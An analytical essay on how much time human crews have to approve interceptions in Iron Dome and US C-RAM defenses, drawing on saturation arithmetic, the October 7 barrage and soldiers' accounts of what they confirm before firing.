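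That assumes a radar can follow the round from early in its flight. The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) lists the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar's range as about 7.5 kilometers, which would cover the whole path here. If the officer had to wait for the gun's own radar, and it had a usable track only at 3 kilometers, the windows would shrink to about 5 and 2 seconds. In this example the outer radars triple the time available to a person, aside from any improvement in accuracy.

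A late approval reduces the gun's chance of a hit less than a missile's. A Tamir launched after its last workable moment cannot reach the rocket. The 45-degree round spends about its last 11 seconds within the gun's range, so an approval 5 seconds late removes about half of the firing time but leaves some chance of a hit.

### Twenty rockets in ten seconds

A crew with 14 seconds to decide on one rocket can look at the map, ask about an aircraft and still approve in time. An attacker can leave the crew too little time for these checks by firing more rockets.

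Suppose 20 rockets appear on the screen at equal intervals over 10 seconds. A single crew judges them one at a time, taking 4 seconds for each, and must judge each rocket within 14 seconds of its appearance. The last deadline falls 24 seconds after the first rocket appears, so the crew can judge at most six rockets, and at least 14 get no individual decision.

Six is also optimistic, because it assumes the crew takes the rockets in the right order. A crew that takes them in order of arrival finishes the first at 4 seconds, the second at 8 and the third at 12. It would finish the fourth at 16 seconds, but that rocket's window closes at 15.6. It would also be too late for every rocket after that, so it judges only three in time. To reach six, it must skip rockets it can no longer judge in time and move on to ones it can. The software could guide that choice. According to Defense Update, Iron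 Dome's display can show targets as a histogram that ranks all those the system is engaging, although the article does not explain what the ranking measures.

At 2 seconds per rocket, a crew could judge only 12 of the 20. Two crews working at the original pace could also judge 12. To judge all 20, one crew could spend no more than 1.2 seconds on each, which is barely enough time to read a label.

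The computer's initial sorting leaves the crew fewer rockets to judge. In 2014, about 18 percent of the projectiles threatened population centers. At that rate, only about 4 of the 20 rockets would need a decision, and one crew could usually judge them all. But the crew would have no time to check the 16 that the computer had dismissed. If an attacker aimed all 20 well enough to hit the same city, the sorting would save no time.

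### Group approval, standing rules and automatic fire

When a crew can't judge every rocket, it can approve several shots together, follow a rule that someone set in advance, or let the system fire by itself. The person's job is quite different in each case.

Under group approval, a single press releases a batch of interceptors. The crew can still hold fire for a reason that affects the whole batch, such as a helicopter crossing the area. But group approval protects poorly against one bad shot among 20 good ones, because the crew would have to find and remove that shot before pressing. According to Defense Update, Iron Dome prompts the operator for permission "to launch the missiles" and begins firing as soon as the operator approves. The plural could mean two missiles at one rocket or a separate missile at each of several. The article describes a plan for each target and does not mention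 batches. The Jerusalem Post's officer spoke of approving an interceptor against "the target". This is weak evidence for one approval per rocket, and it does not exclude a different procedure in a heavy attack.

A standing rule might be to engage every rocket predicted to hit a certain town unless an aircraft is in the way. Lapidot (2016), an interview article about Iron Dome, quotes a similar description of the commander's job, in which he intercepts a target once it meets the criteria for interception. Under such a rule, the crew could spend much less than 4 seconds on each rocket, because the software has already compared the rocket with the criteria and whoever wrote the rule has already made most of the judgments.

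The evidence on automatic fire differs between the two systems. Lapidot reports that a person has to press Iron Dome's launch button, and that defense officials thought the 2014 conflict had shown the choice not to automate it fully was correct. Other writers use looser language. Block's *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* calls Iron Dome both "automated" and "human-in-the-loop" within a few lines, while CEPA cites it as an automated system that acts within preset parameters. Both descriptions can be true of a system that automates every step except the last. These sources don't establish whether the software has an automatic mode that Israel keeps switched off. Adding one would probably be easy, since the computer chooses the target, the launcher and the launch time before the operator presses the button.

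Public documents describe an automatic mode for the land-based Phalanx. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a briefing by the manufacturer, lists "Man-in-the-loop, Autonomous Or Integrated Operation" among the gun's features. According to another slide, the system can take a cue from outside radars or can detect, track and engage targets on its own. The Army's field manual also attributes "autonomous target detection and engagement" to the gun's radar.

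Descriptions of how units work, however, give people a role in the decision to engage. Kenney's operator certifies the target, the solicitation on BidNet Direct gives the final decision to the Battle Captain, and the U.S. Army manual has the platoon leader deal with the base commander over authorization to engage. These documents are compatible with descriptions of an automatic mode, because a unit's procedures can forbid a mode that its gun has. They do not establish whether a unit on a base has ever switched to automatic mode during an attack. Raytheon's data sheet *Land-Based Phalanx Weapon System* (2006) lists "manual override", which would fit either automatic firing or firing that a person must approve.

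The Navy had a clearer reason to automate. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from a US Navy research center, says the Navy's close-in weapons exist to respond faster than a person can. A ship faces missiles that may arrive within seconds, and it can often keep friendly aircraft away from its guns. At a base in Iraq, helicopters landed within the gun's range, and many incoming mortar rounds were slow enough to give an officer several seconds to decide.

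Larger attacks may change that judgment. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the Pentagon's joint missile defense command, said future drone and missile defenses would have to identify a threat, choose the weapon and destroy the target without human involvement. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). He was describing where he would like the technology to go, and his remarks don't show that US C-RAM on bases already works that way.

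### Radar, crew, launcher and stock

A counter-RAM defense is saturated when any one of its parts has more to do than it can handle. That part may be the crew, but reducing the crew's workload can leave another part as the limit.

Iron Dome's radar has the most spare capacity. According to CSIS, its maker claims it can track up to 1,100 targets in air surveillance. Small, fast rockets may be harder to track than aircraft, so the limit for a salvo could be lower, but it would have to fall by a factor of more than 50 before the 20 rockets in the example exceeded it.

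Uzi Rubin, the Israeli missile defense expert, says in Reuters' *Israel’s Iron Dome* that a launcher can fire its full load of 20 interceptors in about 10 seconds. A battery with three or four launchers could therefore fire six to eight Tamirs a second. If a crew spends 4 seconds on each rocket and approves one Tamir for it, the launchers can fire at least 24 times as fast as the crew can approve, and single approvals would leave the launchers idle for most of a heavy attack.

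If the launchers fire at full speed, the defense soon reaches its last limit, the stock of interceptors. A battery of 60 to 80 Tamirs could be empty after 10 seconds, while the same load would last at least 4 minutes if the crew approved launches one at a time. A slow crew therefore conserves interceptors by letting through rockets that the battery could have stopped. Automatic fire could stop more rockets but would use up the interceptors sooner, so it matters much more how many Tamirs the software assigns to each rocket and which rockets it ignores.

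The gun can shoot at only one round at a time, and its magazine lasts about 20 seconds at the higher rate of fire, enough for five targets at 4 seconds each. If several mortar rounds arrive together and each is within range for about 10 seconds, one gun has time for two of them, perhaps three with short bursts. Martin recommends at least two guns per site, partly to cover all directions. Even then, a salvo may overwhelm the guns before it overwhelms the officer, and in that case faster approval would not help much.

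### The morning of October 7

Iron Dome's crews faced their heaviest test when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. The Jerusalem Post reports about 3,000 rockets between 6:30 and 10:30 in the morning, an average of one every 4.8 seconds across the whole country. An officer said the pace stayed high throughout. During the fighting of May 2021, armed groups in Gaza launched 4,070 rockets in about ten days, an average of one every three and a half minutes, according to the Israeli military's figures in Lappin, *Iron Dome sustains interception rate*.

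An interval of 4.8 seconds looks just long enough for a crew that needs 4 seconds per rocket. It isn't, because rockets do not arrive at regular intervals. A model of missile attacks on warships, *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022), treats incoming missiles like customers in a queue. They arrive at random moments, each takes a random time to deal with, and one gets through if it waits longer than it needs to cross the ship's interception zone. The same reasoning works with a crew in place of the ship's weapons. For a single crew, the standard formula for the probability of waiting longer than x seconds is

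P = (λ/μ) e^(−(μ − λ)x)

where λ is the number of rockets arriving per second and μ is the number the crew can judge per second, here 0.25. With a 14-second window and an average of 4 seconds per decision, a rocket can wait about 10 seconds. If one crew had to judge all the rockets of that morning, with one arriving every 4.8 seconds on average, about 55 percent would wait too long. If three crews shared them equally, the figure for each would be about 5 percent, and with ten crews it would be under 1 percent.

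The model overstates the delay because rockets that have passed their deadline stay in its queue and take up the crew's time. More importantly, it understates the danger because it assumes that rockets arrive at random, in small clusters, when an attacker can deliberately launch a hundred at once. CEPA reports as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in May 2021, during a conflict that averaged one every few minutes.

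The October 7 average is a poor guide to what any one crew faced. Ten batteries protected Israel, according to a Raytheon statement quoted by AFCEA, an American association for military electronics. If the rockets had been divided equally, each battery would have faced one every 48 seconds, but batteries near Gaza must have had far more work than those in the north. Many rockets also needed no approval, because they fell short or were heading for open ground.

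Suppose the 3,000 rockets came in 30 volleys of 100, each lasting 20 seconds. The average over the four hours is still one every 4.8 seconds, but five rockets a second arrive during a volley and none arrive for about 96 percent of the time. If a fifth of them threaten defended areas and three batteries share those equally, each crew has about 7 to judge before the last 14-second window closes, 34 seconds after the volley begins. At 4 seconds each, a crew has time to judge 8, which is just enough to approve them one at a time. If the volley doubled to 200 rockets in the same 20 seconds, each crew would have about 13 to judge, far too many to approve one at a time.

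Accounts of how well the defense performed that morning conflict. Moshe Patel, head of the Israel Missile Defense Organization, said in CSIS's *Israel’s Missile Defense Engagements Since October 7th* that the whole architecture worked very well, though his agency develops these systems and so he has a reason to praise them. AFCEA's article says that the attackers overwhelmed the defenses and quotes a speaker who said Israel had "less than a thousand" interceptors against several thousand rockets. That number may count only the loaded missiles, since ten batteries with 60 to 80 Tamirs each have 600 to 800 on their launchers.

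The War Zone's *Continuous Mass Rocket Attacks Pose New Challenges For Israel’s Iron Dome System* similarly calculates that a planned force of 15 batteries with four launchers each could hold 1,200 Tamirs. If 18 percent of the 3,000 rockets were threats, as in 2014, and Israel fired two Tamirs at each, it would have needed about 1,080, more than ten batteries could hold at once. The officer in The Jerusalem Post said her unit did not run out because a separate team kept bringing more, a job in which soldiers were killed. None of these accounts gives the number of rockets that landed because an approval came too late, which would show whether the crews themselves were overwhelmed.

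### Why a good defense can fail suddenly

In *Modeling short-range ballistic missile defense and Israel's Iron Dome system*, Armstrong (2014) built a mathematical model of Iron Dome that accounts for inaccurate rockets, failed interceptions, people taking shelter and mistakes in sorting dangerous rockets from harmless ones. He found that performance can depend heavily on salvo size and that systems with higher interception rates are more "fragile" when overloaded.

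A simplified example explains the second result. Two defenses can each engage 20 rockets per salvo, one with a 90 percent success rate and the other with 50 percent. Against 20 rockets, the better one lets 2 through and the worse one 10. Against 40, neither can engage the extra 20, so the totals are 22 and 30. The better defense still lets fewer through, but its total has risen elevenfold, while the worse one's has tripled. People used to the first result will be badly prepared for the second. The limit of 20 could come from any part of the system. If it came from the crew approving engagements one at a time, changing the procedure could raise it without new equipment.

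CEPA warns that saturating the defense would increase deaths exponentially. In the simple example, the increase is steep but linear, because each rocket beyond the limit adds one that gets through. Deaths could rise faster if a rocket disabled the radar or hit people who had stopped going to shelters because they trusted the defense.

Armstrong also used data from the fighting of November 2012 to estimate that Iron Dome prevented 1,778 casualties and $80 million in property damage, if it performed as Israel claimed. Damage claims from 2012 cast doubt on that performance. He calculated that armed groups in Gaza could have done far more damage by firing their rockets in large salvos, though Israeli attacks on launch teams may have made that difficult. By October 2023 Hamas had evidently found a way to fire large numbers together.

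### The 2026 tests and the laser

Israel has since tried to raise the limit. On June 30, 2026, its defense ministry announced that it had completed tests of an upgraded Iron Dome. According to Israel National News' *Major upgrade boosts Iron Dome's ability to counter UAV swarms* (2026), the improvements cover advanced rockets, cruise missiles, drone swarms and massive barrages fired at very high rates. Patel linked the work to the heavy barrages of the recent wars. Greenberg reports that the ministry declined to give technical details, and neither article gives the number of targets in the air or the share destroyed. The tests therefore indicate what Israel wants from the upgrade but are only weak evidence of how far it has succeeded.

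In the same tests, Iron Dome worked with Iron Beam for the first time. Iron Beam is a laser weapon that destroys targets by heating them, and it was commanded through Iron Dome's network. According to Greenberg, it has a range of up to 10 kilometers and costs a few dollars per pulse, a tiny fraction of the price of a Tamir interceptor. The laser uses no interceptors, so it directly reduces demand on the stock.

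A laser gives the crew little extra time. Its beam covers 10 kilometers almost instantly but must stay on the target for 4 to 5 seconds to destroy it. In the first illustration, replacing 6 seconds of interceptor flight with 5 seconds of laser fire lengthens the crew's window from 14 seconds to 15. One laser can also destroy only one target at a time, at most 15 a minute and fewer if it needs time to swing from one to the next. During the 24 seconds of the 20-rocket salvo, it could destroy perhaps four to six rockets, about as many as the crew could judge one by one.

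The laser also adds a choice of weapon to each decision. Greenberg expects commanders to be able to switch between missile and laser according to the type of threat, the weapons available and the cost. Substantive approval requires a real alternative like this, but someone has to weigh it in the same few seconds. In a dense barrage, the software will probably make the choice and the crew will see the result. Neither report says who approves a laser shot or whether the upgraded system asks for permission differently in a barrage.

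South Korea is preparing for denser fire than Israel has faced from Gaza. In 2021 it approved developing its own system, Low Altitude Missile Defense, to protect the Seoul area from North Korea's long-range artillery. The distances help a little, because a 50-kilometer shot at 45 degrees stays in the air for about 100 seconds. Suppose tracking takes 10 seconds, the interceptor flies for 15 and the interception comes 10 seconds before impact. A person then has about 65 seconds to decide, long enough to consult someone else about a single shell. But if 300 guns and rocket launchers each fired once within a minute, the time for deciding on all of the shots would run out a little over two minutes after the first was tracked. A crew that needed 4 seconds per shot could judge about 31 of them in that time. Judging all 300 would take about ten such crews, sharing the work perfectly.

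## What crews say they confirm before firing

Flight times limit how long a crew has to decide. Public evidence of what the crew does in that time comes from interviews with Israeli soldiers, articles by US military public affairs staff, the trade press and a few pages of released doctrine. According to most of these sources, a person gives permission before Iron Dome or the land-based Phalanx fires, but the sources give much less detail about what that person checks.

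### The permission step in Iron Dome

Iron Dome's computer proposes a shot and waits for the operator's approval before firing. According to Defense Update, the operator can also choose another of the suggested plans or override the system and assign a specific weapon to the target.

Both alternatives involve firing. Defense Update mentions no command for refusing, so an operator who wants to hold fire can presumably leave the request unanswered. That makes refusing easy, but refusals are hard to count because, when a log shows a plan that nobody approved, the officer may have seen an aircraft in the way, or the crew may have been busy with another rocket until it was too late.

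Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’*, an article about crews in the June 2025 war with Iran, describes a typical shift in the control trailer as five soldiers: a commanding officer, a technician and three soldiers with the job title of interceptor. A lieutenant who commanded shifts near Haifa told The Jerusalem Post that he decides for the group and gives them approval to fire. The "operator" in Defense Update's description may therefore be two people, an officer who decides and a soldier who presses the button. A spoken order and the response to it might take one of the three to five seconds that the whole decision lasts.

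### Four targets near Eilat

Lieutenant Dima Kisilov gave the most detailed account of a single decision in Ynet's *Trigger fingers*, an article from April 2017. Two months earlier, he was commanding an Iron Dome shift near Eilat, Israel's southernmost city, when four rockets came from Egypt's Sinai Peninsula at almost 11 at night. He was with another soldier, a technician and two newcomers who were there to learn. They had no warning, and Iron Dome had not intercepted anything at Eilat for two and a half years.

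Four targets appeared on the screen. Kisilov recognized them as a barrage and had just enough time to ask the technician, who was getting slightly different data, what he saw. Once the technician also concluded that the rockets threatened Eilat, Kisilov decided to intercept. The sequence took 14 seconds. Kisilov said an officer has at most 15 seconds for such a rocket, and usually less.

Kisilov said that part of the job is to make sure a target is not a bird. The system picks up birds and clouds along with rockets, he said, and soldiers have to learn to read the data. Software can already rule out most birds by their speed. Perhaps the display shows many of the objects the radar tracks, the computer highlights those it classifies as dangerous, and the officer checks the highlighting. If he asks whether an object moves like a ballistic target, he is applying the same test to the same data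 as the software and will usually get the same answer. He might still catch a gross error, such as a track that jumps across the screen.

Crews at Eilat also have to judge whether a rocket is coming toward Israel or is part of the fighting inside Sinai. They can mostly tell from the predicted impact point, but the prediction is poor early in the flight. An officer who knows of a battle across the border, which the radar does not show, has a reason to wait for a better prediction.

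The technician may have been a more valuable check, but Kisilov didn't explain how the technician's data differed from his own. If both screens used the same radar, asking the technician could have caught a misread screen but not an error in the radar's measurements. If the technician had a separate source, such as a camera, his answer gave Kisilov nearly independent confirmation.

Kisilov seems to have judged the four rockets together, although 14 seconds for four rockets averages 3.5 seconds each, about the pace of a crew that judges them one at a time. He spoke of one barrage, one consultation and one decision, which amounts to group approval however many times somebody had to press the button. Judging them together probably didn't reduce accuracy, since four similar rockets from the same direction are likely to have the same purpose. A barrage that mixed dangerous rockets with harmless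 ones would have been harder to judge as a single event.

When the interviewer asked whether the system does this work for him, Kisilov replied, "there's no such thing as auto-pilot. It's all us." This is good evidence that his crew had to act before anything launched. It is weaker evidence that the software has no automatic mode, because a crew that has learned never to use one would say the same. "All us" is an exaggeration, since the computer had found the targets, calculated their paths and prepared the shots.

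### Time to ask a superior

Kisilov said his instructors taught him that he would have nobody to consult. During training he kept asking them whether he was doing well, but they never answered. Lieutenant O, the officer near Haifa, whom The Jerusalem Post interviewed in early 2024, described a more flexible arrangement. He said some incidents leave only three to five seconds to consider everything and fire, while others allow more time, and the crew can tell which kind it faces from the target's trajectory. When an enemy drone came to collect intelligence, O spoke to a superior, received permission and shot it down.

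Two officers from other Israeli systems told Ynet similar stories. In July 2014, Lieutenant Ron Shavit was serving at a battery of Patriots, a larger air defense missile that had not intercepted anything for Israel in 23 years. He noticed an unfamiliar object on a crowded radar screen, which was a drone from Gaza. He had time to radio the commander of the air force and get approval before he fired. He said such a decision takes between 10 and 45 seconds. In March 2017, Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked saw a missile approaching from Syria and launched an Arrow, which is built to stop long-range ballistic missiles. He consulted nobody, because the missile could have hit while he was asking his superiors.

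In these cases, the speed of the target seems to have determined who made the decision. Shaked was 20, had been with the Arrow battery for six weeks, and was about to fire an expensive missile that Israel rarely used. If cost or rarity had mattered most, a senior officer would have decided. Four incidents can't establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect given the time available.

The type of target also affects what kind of check the approval provides. When O asked for permission, a second person with a wider view of the airspace could have refused. A drone doesn't follow a ballistic path, so the software's prediction of where it will land is less useful, and the crew has to judge whose drone it is and what it is doing. Shavit's account suggests that he noticed the target before any machine had marked it. With a fast rocket, the officer decides alone, but the computer's prediction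 is at its most reliable.

Shaked was alone, but he said that he decided in accordance with his orders and knew his commanders would support him if he did. Afterward, he had to explain himself to the whole battery, and Ehud Barak, a former prime minister, was among those who called the interception unnecessary. Shaked was sure of his identification but remembered feeling uncertain before the army ruled the shot justified.

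### Letting a rocket go

O said that crews shoot down the threat in one incident and let it go in another. This could mean that crews refuse some of the computer's proposals, or that they agree with the computer when it classes a rocket as harmless. The newspaper's example is a rocket that misfires and will hit only empty land. The software would normally propose no shot at such a rocket, so the example supports the second reading.

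An operator named Elisha made a stronger claim in Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome*. He said some situations "cannot be left to a machine to decide" and gave the example of a child playing on sand outside a city, whom the radar would not detect. To protect the child, the crew would have to fire at a rocket the computer had dismissed rather than refuse a shot, and manual override might allow them to do so.

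It is unclear how Elisha would know about the child, because the crew sits in a trailer and watches radar data. They would need a camera, a phone call or general knowledge, such as knowing that families go to a certain beach on Saturdays. A camera or a call is unlikely to help within a few seconds. General knowledge is more useful before an attack, when somebody can add the beach to the defended area.

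Elisha was more convincing about ammunition. If the crew wastes interceptors on stray rockets, he said, it will have none ready for those heading toward towns. The article adds that reloading takes some minutes, so the soldiers have to decide how many rockets to shoot down in one barrage. That depends on what the enemy will do next, which a commander with fresh intelligence may predict better than the software. Still, Israel Today is a poor source for technical detail. It calls the Tamir heat-seeking, while CSIS describes an interceptor that homes in with its own radar. The article also does not explain whether soldiers choose rocket by rocket or follow an order given before the barrage.

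*The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome*, an IDF profile of one battery after the 2014 war, reports that soldiers take less than seven seconds to decide. That falls between O's shortest cases and Kisilov's 14 seconds, but the profile is unreliable on numbers. It credits Iron Dome with around 1,200 interceptions in the war, while CSIS counts 735. It also credits the crews with saving millions of lives, and even two million would be more than 1,600 for each interception it counts.

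A major in the same profile said that the system "doesn't work by itself." He then praised the hard work of his soldiers, whose duties included repairs and guarding the battery, so he may have meant only that the equipment needs people, not that a person controls the launch.

### "Automatic in your head"

Lieutenant N, who served in an Iron Dome battery near Gaza, was asleep when the attack of October 7, 2023, began at 6:30 a.m. She was not due on shift until 8:00. When the sirens went off, she ran to the battery in about 45 seconds to help the officer on duty, took over command and stayed until 10:30. Her screen filled with rockets while Hamas fighters attacked on the ground nearby, and she and another commander had to follow both. She also had to decide how much to tell soldiers whose families lived in the places under attack.

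Four hours was not unusually long, since a normal shift in 2025 lasted about three and a half, but the pace was exceptional. N told The Jerusalem Post that her responses were "all automatic in your head." When she stopped to think about what was happening, she could not understand it. Unlike Kisilov, she did not describe one particular decision, and she mentioned no rocket that she questioned or refused.

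An automatic response can be a skill rather than a formality, as when an experienced driver brakes for a child in the road without deliberating. Iron Dome crews train to respond this way. In Ynet's *Vigilant to threat from Iran*, an article from early 2026, a battery commander described a month spent mostly on simulator training and live-fire drills. Someone with that training may recognize a normal rocket in a second and quickly notice when something looks wrong.

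Approving by habit is risky because a trained response works best on the cases the training covered. If an Israeli helicopter had flown low toward the fighting that morning, from the same direction as the rockets, an officer approving by habit would have depended on the software to keep the interceptors away from it. N doesn't mention such a case, so it's unclear whether she could have caught one. Her account does show that an officer who takes her job seriously can approve shots without consciously deliberating when the attack is heavy enough.

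### From alarm to gun at an American base

The fullest public account of the American firing chain comes from Victory Base Complex, a large US base near Baghdad. *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (Hiatt, 2010) describes a unit of 60 soldiers and 55 sailors that ran the sensors, sirens and guns there. The operators had between 3 and 30 seconds to determine where a round might land and whether a gun could reach it.

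The soldiers who make that decision work in a room away from the guns, called the engagement operations cell or center. According to Meador (2020), in *5-5th ADA Soldiers certify joint C-RAM training*, its crew consists of one officer, one noncommissioned officer and two junior enlisted soldiers. The officer at Victory Base had the title of battle captain. Put together, the public accounts give roughly this sequence once the FAAD C2 software has predicted the impact point:

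1. The crew checks that the track behaves like a rocket or mortar round.
2. The crew checks that the airspace is clear.
3. The battle captain gives the command to fire.
4. The gun, which the cell controls remotely, engages the round.

Soldiers' accounts of how they check a track differ. Alperin (2009), in *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond*, reported that someone must confirm an incoming mortar round before the Phalanx will fire. He wrote that the sergeant in charge of the center used radar data to work out the mortar's type, speed and trajectory. No one can calculate a trajectory by hand in a few seconds, so the sergeant was probably interpreting figures from the computer, or studying earlier attacks during quiet hours. The mistake Alperin mentioned was a false alarm that sends people to shelter unnecessarily.

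If the crew only compares the track with the known speed and path of a mortar round, the check largely repeats the software's work, as Kisilov's check for birds did. The airspace check adds more, because even a perfect track of a mortar round does not show whether a helicopter is on the other side of the base. The U.S. Army field manual states that the Sentinel radar, which belongs to the same units as the guns, can interrogate aircraft. The radar sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers it. This helps identify friendly aircraft without relying on the mortar's track. None of the accounts explains whether the battle captain reads the result on a screen, hears from the control tower or does both.

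The accounts also differ on the alarm. In Kenney's account, the operator certifies the target, then the siren sounds, and then the gun fires. DVIDS's *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009) describes a C-RAM operator at Basra, in southern Iraq, who sounded the general alarm himself while tracking rockets one night. According to the procurement notice on BidNet Direct, the software sets off local warnings. Procedures may have differed between bases and years, or the writers may have simplified them.

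Whether a crew sounds the alarm before or after certifying the target affects how long people have to take cover. In *Base defense a joint effort* (Harding, 2010), a battery commander at Basra said C-RAM gave them three to five seconds of warning. If the crew took two seconds to certify the target first, a five-second warning would shrink to three. Sounding the alarm first avoids that delay, but the same commander acknowledged that the system was "not 100 percent accurate," so the unit would have to accept some false alarms.

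### The soldiers beside the gun

At Victory Base, an armed sailor stood at each gun around the clock. Hiatt described these sailors as the first to deal with technical problems and did not describe them as deciding when to shoot. According to a Virginia National Guard photo caption (2022), the operations center controls engagements. According to the U.S. Army manual, the command software sends engagement commands to the gun.

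In *Iowa Soldiers make history in U.S. Army air defense mission* (Smith, 2022), two soldiers who served at Al Asad, a base in western Iraq, described the job. They worked in two-person teams, in shifts of about 12 hours. Specialist Kristian Kelly, who was at a gun that shot down a drone in June 2021, called himself the gun's babysitter and said he made sure it was "fed" and ready. At another gun, Specialist Corbin Doll heard the order "Prepare to engage" over the radio as he readied his weapon. The team thus has to ready the gun before it can fire, but neither soldier claimed to have chosen the target or given permission to fire.

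Crews spent most of their time waiting. One member of the unit estimated that a soldier spent more than 2,500 hours at the guns over nine months, and the base faced about 40 attacks in that period. If half of them came during a given soldier's shifts, that soldier saw about one attack for every 125 hours on watch.

This arrangement depends on good communication between the gun crew and the engagement cell. According to Army Technology, a trainer at Fort Sill said that getting the two to communicate was among the hardest parts of certification. Each had to learn what the other does.

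The battle captain can keep the gun from firing by withholding the order, at least if the unit has not switched on an automatic mode. It is less clear who can stop the gun once it has started. Raytheon's data sheet lists a manual override, but the soldiers' accounts do not say who holds it or whether the team at the gun may use it without asking the cell. Army Technology reports that the gun destroyed a target in training with a four-second burst at 75 rounds per second. If someone saw a helicopter just as such a burst began and took two seconds to recognize the danger and get the gun to stop, the gun would already have fired 150 rounds. The check before firing therefore matters much more to the helicopter's safety than the authority to interrupt a burst.

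### Four or five seconds at Bagram

The shortest time for a complete American sequence comes from Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Ohio National Guard (2017) wrote that its soldiers took 4 to 5 seconds to watch the sky, identify a possible threat, inform the Emergency Operations Center, confirm the threat was real, and then engage and neutralize it.

Taken literally, this figure leaves almost no time for a decision. A four-second burst like the one in training would use up nearly all of the available time, and the bullets need another second or two to reach a distant target. Even with a two-second burst and one second of bullet flight, the crew would have only one or two seconds to identify the threat, report it and confirm it. The figure may cover only the time up to the order to fire, or it may describe the fastest case. It falls within the 3 to 30 seconds that Hiatt reported and within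 the calculated windows for a gun.

The mention of an Emergency Operations Center is also puzzling, because it suggests that the crew had to notify another headquarters during those few seconds. The writer may have spelled out EOC incorrectly, since American air defenders use that abbreviation for their own engagement operations cell. If so, the crew was only reporting to the people who controlled the gun, which would make the short time easier to believe.

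The team's captain credited practice. His soldiers spent three months at Fort Sill and carried out 250 training engagements, nearly three a day, to build their skills and "muscle memory." This training must have made them faster and probably helped them recognize a normal mortar track at a glance.

How much these drills teach soldiers about refusing to fire depends on how many of them should end without a shot. If all 250 targets were real mortar rounds or rockets in clear airspace, the soldiers never practiced refusing. The exercise described in Army Technology sounds like this, since a sergeant reported that the soldiers intercepted every target that came toward them. Meador mentions a briefing on the exercise's rules of engagement, so instructors do cover when soldiers may fire. The articles don't describe a drill in which a helicopter crosses the line of fire and the crew has to hold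 back. The Army may well run such drills without the articles mentioning them, because a successful interception is more newsworthy.

### Drones over Baghdad

Crews have recently had to deal with drones, which fit this training less well. The shoot-down at Al Asad in June 2021 was the first time US C-RAM had destroyed a drone outside training. Kelly said his trainers had told him what to do about a drone but also that he would not encounter one. Meador reported that by January 2020, crews at Fort Sill were getting two practice scenarios and two chances to engage a live drone. The trainers called this familiarization and did not certify anyone to engage drones.

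Shooting down drones became a regular task for C-RAM in 2026. After the war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on February 28, Iraqi armed groups repeatedly sent drones toward the US embassy in Baghdad. On March 17, a Reuters witness saw at least three heading for the embassy. C-RAM shot down two, and the third struck inside the compound (Reuters, 2026). The attack also included rockets and at least two more drones. Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM Proves Counter-Drone Role Against Iranian Drone Attack* credits the system with "consistent effectiveness" in defending the embassy, which is hard to reconcile with the drone that got through.

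A crew can confirm a mortar round by its path, but a drone doesn't follow that path, so they have to establish that it isn't a friendly drone or another aircraft before firing over a city. A small drone is also slower, which can give them more time. At an assumed 50 meters per second, it takes 40 seconds to cross the gun's 2-kilometer range, while a mortar round at 200 meters per second takes 10. A battle captain with 40 seconds could ask someone else, as O and Shavit did. But if buildings hide the drone until it is 500 meters away, only 10 seconds remain before impact, and firing takes up some of that time.

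The reports from Baghdad do not show which of these situations the crews faced or who gave permission. Army Recognition says the system can engage threats autonomously, but notes that official details are limited and does not say whether crews at the embassy used it that way.

An incident on April 28 comes closest to showing a decision. According to Shafaq News' *US Embassy activates C-RAM after drone detected over Baghdad Green Zone*, Iraqi air defenses tracked a drone of unknown origin over the Green Zone, the fortified district that contains the embassy. The embassy then activated C-RAM but did not intercept the drone. The crew may have prepared the gun, judged that the drone was no danger and held fire. It is equally possible that the gun fired and missed, or that the embassy only sounded its sirens. A deliberate refusal to fire would be the kind of case that the interviews lack, but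 the report relies on a single security source, and "activated" could describe any of these events.

Airwars (2026), an organization that tracks civilian harm, collected conflicting reports about an incident on March 30 in Baghdad's Shalchiya area, near the Green Zone. One report blamed munitions from the embassy's defenses for injuries to several people. In another, a police official said that debris from a drone intercepted by Iraqi air defenses had injured one civilian. The first account is possible because the gun's self-destructing ammunition still drops fragments, which gives crews a reason to hesitate over a city that they would not have over desert.

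The attacks had not ended by autumn. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026), the embassy said on October 27 that it had foiled an attack by two drones on the Green Zone. *Loud bang as drone is intercepted in Baghdad* (Mahmoud, 2026) reported one unidentified drone. Vetogate credited the embassy's defenses but did not name the weapon, so the gun may not have been used.

### The accounts side by side

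The table compares accounts by soldiers and official writers. Shavit's case involves the Patriot, which is not a counter-RAM system, but it shows how the procedure can change when a target is slow.

| Case | What the crew confirmed | Who decided | Reported time | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome, four rockets, Eilat, 2017 (Ynet) | Targets were ballistic and threatened Eilat | Shift commander, after asking a technician | 14 s | Hold fire; choose another plan or weapon |
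| Iron Dome, rockets, Haifa area, 2024 (The Jerusalem Post) | "Many factors," not listed | Shift officer | 3–5 s in the shortest cases | Let the rocket go |
| Iron Dome, drone, Haifa area (The Jerusalem Post) | Not stated | Shift officer, with a superior's permission | More than for a rocket | Superior could refuse |
| Patriot, drone from Gaza, 2014 (Ynet) | Unfamiliar object was hostile | Battery officer, with the air force commander's approval | 10–45 s | Superior could refuse |
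| US C-RAM, Victory Base, 2010 (Hiatt) | Track fitted a rocket or mortar round; airspace was clear | Battle captain | 3–30 s | Withhold the order |
| US C-RAM, Bagram, 2017 (Ohio National Guard) | Threat was real | Not stated | 4–5 s for everything | None described |
| US C-RAM, drones, Baghdad, 2026 (Reuters) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None described |

The first row includes choosing another plan or weapon because Defense Update describes it as a general feature of Iron Dome. Kisilov did not say he considered it. An officer with a few seconds probably chooses between firing the recommended shot and not firing, because comparing two interception plans would take time he could spend checking the target.

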